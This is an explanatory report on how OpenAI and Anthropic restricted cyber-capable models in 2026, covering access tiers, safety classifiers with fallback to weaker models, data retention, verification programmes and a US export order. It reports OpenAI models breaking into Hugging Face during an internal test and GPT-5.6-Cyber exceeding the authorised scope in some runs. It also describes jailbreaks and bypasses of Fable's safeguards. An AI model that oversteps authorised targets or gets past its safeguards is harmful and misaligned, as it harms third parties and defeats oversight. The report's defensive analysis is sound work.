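In July, several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their attack skills with reduced safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion and had begun investigating it with their own open-source models before OpenAI contacted them. OpenAI brought the company into its trusted access programme only afterwards. Checking customers would not have prevented the breach, because no customer was involved.

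OpenAI released Astra in September with the Critical rating confirmed. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes which of the model's abilities OpenAI gave to which users. The public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. A small group of testers got fuller access first, and OpenAI said it would extend that access through Daybreak. OpenAI was thus relying on access tiers to release a model it considered capable of autonomously attacking hardened systems.

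OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, its 5 November announcement of a specialised version, stresses that the model stays within the scope a researcher sets. OpenAI tested this with a difficult task surrounded by out-of-bounds services that were deliberately easy to attack. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%, or about one run in 18. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it saw no violations by the new model. The older model's rate is high for a product whose customers promise to touch only systems they have permission to test. Even an honest, fully verified tester could have broken that promise solely because of how the model behaved.

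GPT-6 Cyber has the same Critical rating as Astra. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. These attacks could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it.

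As with the August model, most of this ability seems to come from the general model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks, but Irregular, an outside laboratory that tested both, found them broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in challenges that OpenAI built.

By late November the programme's help pages gave these terms for each model:

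| Model | Everyone | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
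| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Blue does less to loosen safeguards on OpenAI's newest models than it did when it began. In August it loosened them on OpenAI's best public model. By November a user with Blue alone got looser safeguards only on models up to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and needed an organisation with Red for anything newer. OpenAI said on 5 November that it was extending early access to Astra through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. This was apparently an exception, since the help pages still gave standard safeguards as the rule.

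### The conditions of access

OpenAI controls access to both tiers through identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed statements that the work is lawful and authorised. Individual applicants must be at least 18. OpenAI also asks companies about their security expertise and the work they want to support. It states that a contract or purchase cannot guarantee access.

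Even after approval, an administrator has to turn on the looser safeguards for particular employees or projects, and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user also has to turn them on for a request. These steps protect against carelessness as much as malice, because an employee who uses the same account for ordinary programming gets the standard safeguards by default.

Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key. The key holds a secret that never leaves the device, and it responds to login requests only from the genuine site. A thief who has bought the password, or tricked the user into typing it on a fake page, still can't log in. This prevents much of the trade in stolen accounts, but it doesn't protect API access, where a program identifies itself with a string of characters that a thief can copy. For GPT-6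 Cyber, OpenAI therefore accepts API requests by default only from network addresses the customer has registered. Malware on an approved machine would get around both measures, because the machine is on the right network and its owner has already logged in.

Daybreak customers may not resell their access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into products for their own clients. OpenAI can't vet a security firm's users if it never learns who they are. Under rules announced in June, it makes an exception for selected partners. Security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike could use GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards inside products they sell, while their customers got the results without direct access to the model. This benefits organisations that would never apply for access themselves, but it relies on the partner to notice if one of its customers is an attacker.

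### Privacy and insiders

Verifying users links a real name to every request, and Wybitul acknowledges that this creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. The risk is especially high in security work, because a tester's prompts may describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed. Wybitul proposes a clear privacy policy and logging tools that report patterns of use without exposing individual conversations.

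OpenAI has partly addressed the privacy objection. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, so a customer who wants its prompts deleted has to arrange that separately. A customer with zero retention who wants GPT-6 Cyber must also set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system of automated checks. Under that arrangement, OpenAI still knows who the customer is but sees less of its work, which leaves investigators with less evidence when something looks wrong.

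Insiders are a harder problem. An identity check establishes who someone is when they apply, but an employee with an honest record may later sell access, attack a former employer or test a system without permission. Neither the attestation nor having a name on file stops a determined insider in the act. The attestation does give OpenAI grounds to respond afterwards, and knowing their names are on file may deter some users, more so than it did on Grok, because these users have jobs and professional reputations to lose.

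Monitoring could catch misuse by verified users, but only if OpenAI can tell a permitted target from a forbidden one. A penetration test of a bank looks much like an attack on it, and the permission is in a contract that the monitoring system doesn't have. In June, OpenAI said it would work with business customers and partners to build details of the systems they operate or protect into its safeguards. Those details could at least help it detect when a bank's security team starts probing a hospital. Consultants who test a new client every month would be harder to cover because their permitted targets keep changing.

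OpenAI's verification process has also failed because of a technical fault. OpenAI found the fault during the summer, removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts and apologised. Some of these users could reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI did not say whether any of the affected users had misused their access.

### Who is left out, and who decides

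O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model is a practical response to its dual-use abilities, but objects that the programme benefits large companies, which can afford to meet its conditions. Those companies rely on open-source software maintained by volunteers and very small teams with no security budget. OpenAI's own June announcement cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard that supports the point. In 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

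The rules of the two tiers partly support O'Shei. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only businesses can apply for Red, though OpenAI has made exceptions for a few individuals. An independent researcher who looks for serious flaws in open-source code therefore can't apply for the models that OpenAI trained for that work. The rule excludes experts as well as amateurs, because some of the best finders of software flaws have always worked alone.

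OpenAI's response is to bring help to the maintainers through an initiative called Patch the Planet, which pays expert researchers to work with open-source projects using OpenAI's models. More than 30 projects had joined by June, including cURL and Python. The researchers check each finding before it reaches the maintainers, who would otherwise have to sort through thousands of automated reports, many of them wrong. The company has also raised its offer of free credits from $10 million to $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. These measures address the problem for the projects they reach, but those projects depend on help that OpenAI and its partners choose to give, and a maintainer who wants to run the tests alone still has to get through the application.

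Wybitul notes that professional certificates are not available everywhere, so a scheme that relies on them would exclude qualified researchers outside the richest countries, regardless of their intentions. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and, until that succeeds, having staff review such cases by hand. OpenAI has made trusted access agreements with the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and with EU institutions. Those agreements help agencies in countries that already have many security firms, but they do little for a lone researcher in Nairobi, and a process without appeals is far from the manual review Wybitul suggests.

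When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Yet OpenAI does so when it considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which is a judgement about importance and has little to do with whether the applicant is honest. A company with limited capacity to review applicants probably can't avoid some ranking of this kind, but it favours organisations that are already prominent.

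OpenAI also sells security products and, as Shao reports, sees them as important to increasing its sales to businesses. It could in principle refuse a competitor, and a rejected applicant would have no outside body to complain to. Shevlane earlier suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, but Daybreak's published rules don't give them that role. A rejected applicant can still apply to other companies. Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual security restrictions, and Anthropic runs its own verification scheme. However, an attacker can also apply to all three companies, and needs only one to approve them by mistake.

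After the July breach, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI shares that aim but wants defenders to get access before attackers do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack abilities become widely available. On this view, verifying users only has to keep attackers out until defenders have fixed the vulnerabilities the models can find.

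The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the quality of the check. OpenAI said in June that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to patching them. The first five-day sprint of Patch the Planet produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of merged patches. By early November, Mozilla, which has paid staff and a long-established security team, had shipped fixes for many but not all of the 81 Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber had helped to find. A volunteer project with the same number of serious flaws would need much longer, and its users would be exposed throughout if a comparable model became available without a check.

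## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells a single model with different filters around it, whereas OpenAI had to retrain its models before they would do most of a penetration tester's work. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so customers could not get Mythos by paying more, unlike Grok's users, who could buy Spicy Mode.

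Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have the same weights. Fable has safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and requests about building frontier AI models. Anthropic at first limited requests in the last category without telling users. It lifted the cybersecurity classifiers for the first Mythos customers.

Anthropic had been looking for a way to release a model this strong since April, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that secure critical software. By June it was also less sure about the biological risks. In the system card for the new pair, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the world-class experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but found this much harder to judge than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers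 without safeguards in place. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the company released Fable with classifiers it knew were too broad.

Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

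### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose a user asks Fable to turn a software flaw into a working attack. A classifier checks both the request and Fable's reply. If either looks like a potentially harmful security task, the classifier stops Fable from responding.

What happens next depends on how the user reached the model. On Anthropic's website and in its apps, the request goes automatically to a model from the weaker Claude Opus line, which at launch was Opus 4.8. The user gets an answer from Opus and a notice naming the model that wrote it. The API that developers use to send messages to Claude blocks the request by default and returns a refusal with a category, such as cybersecurity. Developers can write code to try another model, or they can ask Anthropic to make the switch on its servers and record it in the response.

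The API default gives developers control over which model their product uses, but it can cause long tasks to stop partway through. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* compared the September version of Fable with its predecessor. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, any task where the safeguards intervened scored zero for both models. On most of the other tests, Opus finished the task, which lowered the score less. Similarly, if the safeguards intervene after a business's agent has been working for hours, either the task stops or a weaker model completes it.

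Fallback makes a broad classifier easier to tolerate, since a user whose harmless question triggers it still gets an answer. It also makes Fable harder to distil, because Opus answers once the classifier recognises the attempt, and a model trained on those answers learns from a weaker model. But a visible notice lets attackers see which requests the classifier caught, as a plain refusal would, so they can reword them and try again. Only monitoring the account over time can detect the repeated attempts.

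### How well the classifiers held

Anthropic published several kinds of evidence with the launch.

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of user sessions with any fallback | Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Cyberattack tasks with blocking on and no attempt to evade it | Anthropic | Fable made no progress |
| Automated attacker with 400 turns to complete a short, mostly simple task | Anthropic | Fable resisted better than earlier public Claude models |
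| Bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | Outside researchers | No universal jailbreak |
| Single harmful requests, plain or with one of 30 public jailbreak techniques | An outside partner that Anthropic did not name | Fable complied with none |
| Brief first round of testing | UK AI Security Institute | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |

The first three results come from Anthropic alone. Outsiders produced the others, but it was Anthropic that reported them in its announcement.

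The 5% figure measures inconvenience to users, not whether the classifiers flagged the right sessions. It is also an average, and someone who works in security or biology would see far more fallbacks than someone who writes marketing copy. For the cyberattack tasks, Anthropic set Fable to block flagged requests outright so that Opus could not complete them and affect the result. The score of zero shows that the classifiers recognise undisguised attacks, which is the minimum barrier a real attacker would face.

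The bug bounty was a harder test because its participants were trying to break the safeguards, but 1,000 hours is only about six months' work for one person, and a criminal group or a state could put in many more. The UK AI Security Institute's partial success is better evidence of what skilled attackers can do, since it took a single team a short time. The institute had also found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, often within hours. Fable seems to have resisted attack better at first, though the institute may not have had the same time or access in both cases.

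Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1 in September, the company said it had no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. These claims differ because a jailbreak that works across many requests can still rank below critical, for instance if it takes great skill to use.

Within days of the launch, Amazon's researchers found a smaller bypass of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Their report led to the government order that took both models offline in June. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small,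 cheap models. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers no abilities they couldn't already get from other models.

### The safety margin

Fable had blocked such requests because of its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately sets a classifier to block. No classifier sorts every request correctly, so the provider has to choose whether to err toward blocking harmless requests or allowing harmful ones. Anthropic set the classifier to allow a request about security only if it looks very clearly safe. The classifier blocks plainly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, ambiguous ones, such as one to look for vulnerabilities, and some that are very likely innocent. Anthropic made the safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch.

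A wide margin catches harmful requests that look milder than they are. It also limits what weak jailbreaks can do, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only the innocent requests just inside it. Reaching the dangerous ones takes a much better jailbreak. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of the weak kind. Amazon's may have gone a little further, since Anthropic gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request.

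Anthropic responded to Amazon's report by training another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It admitted that this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging.

### One hundred harmful requests in a million

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people when harmful requests are rare. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Fable's real traffic.

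| Illustrative example | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 flagged requests, 9,999 (99.0%) are harmless. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless request in a hundred, but there are almost ten thousand harmless requests for every harmful one. As a result, it stops about 101 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

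Catching more of the harmful requests would barely reduce the share of flags that are wrong. If the classifier caught all 100, that share would still be 99.0%. Reducing false alarms would help more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.15% of harmless requests instead of 1%, false alarms would fall from 9,999 to about 1,500, though they would still make up 94% of all flags. The share also depends on how many requests are harmful. With 1,000 harmful requests in the million and the original 1% false alarm rate, about 91% of the flags would be wrong.

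A provider can therefore infer very little about a user from one flag. Banning everyone the classifier flagged would remove about a hundred innocent customers for each attacker, whereas sending their requests to Opus would only lower the quality of the answers somewhat. The provider also has to consider how much harm a missed request could do. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic's preference for false alarms is reasonable. If it could only produce a routine piece of hacking code that Haiku would also write, interrupting thousands of programmers to catch it is hard to justify.

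### Narrowing the blocks

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the launch met a swift backlash from AI researchers because the classifiers rerouted questions about biology, chemistry and security. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model.

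Fable's safeguards affected biologists most, since at launch they blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company no longer trusted that to be enough. One reason was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Several AI models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they outperformed sophisticated AI models built for work on proteins, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

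It is hard to block such work without also blocking medical research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request for help with that step would look much like one for help making a poison.

Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier on 7 August. Its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to block and allow, to describe harmless uses in detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable could now interpret a patient's lab results or explain a symptom. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, so it remained unusable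 for professional biology research and drug development.

This figure gives the base-rate arithmetic some support from real use. If fallbacks fell by 85% on the same traffic, then at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer. A month later, however, Anthropic described the result more narrowly, as 85% fewer fallbacks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which would mean that the total fell by less. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gave no catch rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier misses more of the requests it should block.

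The security classifiers changed in September with Fable 5.1. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. This was partly because the classifiers were more precise and partly because Anthropic now allows Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. In June, Anthropic had trained a classifier to stop Fable from doing a similar search for Amazon's researchers.

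Fable 5.1 still routes requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and finding flaws in binaries, the compiled form in which companies usually ship software, to Opus. Whether someone has source code or only a binary is a sensible rough test of who is asking, because people with a program's source code often own or help maintain it, while anyone can get a binary. But much of the world's most important software is open source, so attackers can get its code as easily as maintainers can.

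### Lifting one domain at a time

Professionals who still run into these blocks can apply for Mythos, but approval lifts only the safeguards for their own field, so "Mythos" refers to several configurations of the same model. In June, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cybersecurity blocks. Glasswing members had the cybersecurity blocks lifted but kept those for biology and chemistry.

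The case for lifting safeguards one domain at a time is that a credential in one field proves little in another. A university post in virology and an approved laboratory are good evidence that someone needs to ask about viral proteins, but no evidence that they have permission to break into a bank's network. This approach also limits the damage from a stolen account or a dishonest employee, because the cybersecurity classifiers still apply to a thief who takes over a biologist's account.

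Separate classifiers make it easy to lift safeguards in one domain but not the other, since the same weights can run in all four configurations. Retraining, OpenAI's method for its Cyber models, would require a new model for each combination. Separate approvals are less convenient for work that crosses fields. For example, a team securing a DNA-synthesis company's software might need two approvals for one project.

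### Thirty days of records

The classifiers assess each request as it arrives. As the base-rate example shows, one flag is weak evidence of misuse, but a series of flags is stronger evidence. If the errors in that example were spread evenly across users, an ordinary account would get about one flag per 100 requests, and an account sending only harmful requests would get about 99. Real errors are uneven because security professionals trigger the classifiers far more often than other legitimate users do. To distinguish these professionals from attackers, someone has to review an account's requests over days or weeks, which is possible only if the requests are recorded.

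With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that all traffic on Mythos-class models be retained for 30 days. It promised to use the data only for safety, log every time staff looked at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Such misuse is hard to detect without a record of how the real customer normally behaves.

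The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, but not ordinary subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It applies wherever a customer uses the model, including through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. A bank that wanted to keep its zero-retention agreement therefore could not use Anthropic's best model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that the rule overrode the agreements they had already negotiated, with no way to opt out.

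Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept even when they agreed with the reason. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal papers, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, and an Anthropic employee investigating an alert would not be authorized to see them.

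Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers and announced in September. A customer can keep its records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a moving window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Any alert goes to the customer, whose own staff investigate it. Anthropic does not charge for the service, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage.

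Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm therefore has to find the staff to deal with the alerts. The system works well for cases of stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It offers less protection when a firm's managers approve of the misuse, because they could ignore the alert and nobody at Anthropic would read it. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, OpenAI staff at least learn the category and severity of what the system found.

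CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called the change a reversal, less than three months after the rule began. The headline overstated the change for Mythos, since the product page for Mythos 5.2, published in November, still gives 30-day retention as the default. The new system was due in phases from the autumn, but the same page described it as still unavailable. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention, so for them Anthropic has neither the records it called necessary in June nor the system meant to replace them.

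### The verification programmes

When Fable came out, Anthropic had no formal procedure for deciding who got Mythos. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios, and a week before Fable's launch the company had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, gave vetted security professionals Opus and Sonnet models with looser classifiers, but not Mythos.

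In August, Anthropic gave more defenders indirect access to Mythos 5 by adding it to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Customers of such a product get the model's findings but can't prompt it freely, so the provider needs to know less about them.

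On 6 October the company merged Glasswing and the older scheme into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that all three include Mythos 5.1 and later models. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, sets out the conditions. Defense Access covers work such as monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malware, and individual researchers may apply. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is the highest tier. Each higher tier removes more of the cybersecurity blocks and requires stricter identity and security checks.

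The first two tiers closely resemble OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red, including the rule that only organisations may apply for offensive work. But Anthropic includes its strongest models in every tier and varies how much it unblocks, whereas Blue leaves the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. An individual researcher who finds flaws in open-source code can therefore apply to use Mythos for defensive work, but not to write the exploits that prove a flaw is serious.

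Anthropic has also been stricter about how users log in. Those with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a login method that resists phishing and to stop using API keys, which a thief can copy. Removing API keys protects against this theft more completely than OpenAI's limit on network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber, but it creates some difficulty for teams whose tools depend on the keys.

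Under the October terms, members also had to accept data retention, a rule that Anthropic had relaxed for some of them by November.

Biologists apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic set up in partnership with the US government. It enrolled its first participants around the time of the 5.1 release. Participants use Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional research and keep all the other blocks. The biology classifier is not fully off for them, so some requests will still be out of bounds.

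Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations in security and biomedical research to the two programmes. The price for both fell to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

### Scores with and without the safeguards

Because Fable and Mythos have the same weights, any real difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. Anthropic has published both models' scores on two general tests.

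| Test | Version | Fable | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 5.1 | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 5.2 | 74.6% | 75.3% |

The safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's programming score by about five percentage points, with the loss coming from tasks where a classifier intervened and Opus took over. The gap on scientific research may be due to chance, because it is smaller than the 3.5 to 4.5 point margin of error that Anthropic gave for the same test in September. The two products perform nearly the same on general work, as expected if the classifiers seldom intervene.

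The gap is large in cybersecurity. The system card for the first pair reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus was handling the tasks. At OpenAI, removing the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of advanced attack requests it completed by only half a percentage point. The companies used different tests, but the contrast suggests that OpenAI relies more on trained refusals for such requests and Anthropic more on classifiers. That makes Anthropic's safeguards easier to adjust for a vetted customer, but it also leaves less protection against someone who gets past the classifiers.

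The scores for Mythos 5.2 raise another problem for fallback. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5.1 and with Opus 5.5, a generally available model that it tested with safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target, in 24 hours | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

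On all three tests, Opus 5.5 beat the Mythos model that Anthropic had restricted to vetted users in September. Passing flagged requests from Fable to Opus protects the public only if Opus is too weak to do serious harm, and each new Opus is stronger than the last. Anthropic has at times used an older Opus as the fallback. In its tests of Fable 5.1, it sent flagged biology tasks to Opus 5 but still sent flagged security tasks to Opus 4.8. The alternative is to put strong safeguards on the fallback model as well, and by October Anthropic's public version of Opus 5.5 also blocked most cybersecurity work. Fable could then pass an unverified defender's request to Opus, only for Opus to refuse it too.

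## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence from his department before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, but not to permanent residents.

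Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours, because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address and a payment card do not show citizenship. Passport checks at sign-up would have established the nationality of individual subscribers, but not of employees using a business account. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that a foreign employee could reach a restricted model without logging in to Claude, through an internal tool that automatically sends requests to the model.

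### What counts as an export

Export controls are rules on which goods, software and technology people may send abroad, and to whom. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them for civilian technology that also has military uses. A "deemed export" takes place within the United States. For example, if an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to India.

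Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence services. That rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order also barred Canadians.

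It is doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives answers and never sees the weights, the design or the code, so Anthropic has not released the technology to that user. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions from between 2009 and 2014 which concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

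In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's legal theory more plausible. The weights are clearly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees. The government could also argue that some answers, such as those that help someone build a cyberweapon, are controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Fable's safeguards blocked such answers, which was the point in dispute.

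The Harvard essay also considers an argument the government might make from distillation: if outsiders can reproduce a model's abilities from its answers, giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay notes in response that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though people can, with much work, recover the source code from it. The case for treating distillation as a release is weaker still, because distillation produces a different model. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

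### Two accounts of the bypass

The order came after Amazon's researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whom Rozenshtein quotes, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

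Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House, but Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The weaker models that matched Fable in the company's later tests included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If those tests are right, barring foreigners from Fable did not keep that particular ability from Chinese intelligence.

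Officials could still reasonably worry that a method that got past Fable's classifiers for a simple task might, with more work, have got past them for a dangerous one, since Fable has the same weights as Mythos. Anthropic's comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and a persistent attacker might have obtained more. But Lutnick's letter gave the company no details of the concern, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre later examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency order was weak.

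### Why Mythos returned first

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex to his letter, and to their foreign employees. These were US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 companies and institutions. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access to Mythos. Fable remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

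Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable, the public one, most likely because the jailbreak mattered only for Fable. Mythos's approved users already had the cybersecurity blocks lifted, so a way around those blocks gave them nothing new. The choice of users protected Mythos, and officials could review the hundred or so named organisations one at a time. They could not do that for a product offered to hundreds of millions of people, so Fable could not return until Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The list of approved organisations also removed the need to check passports, because it exempted their foreign employees.

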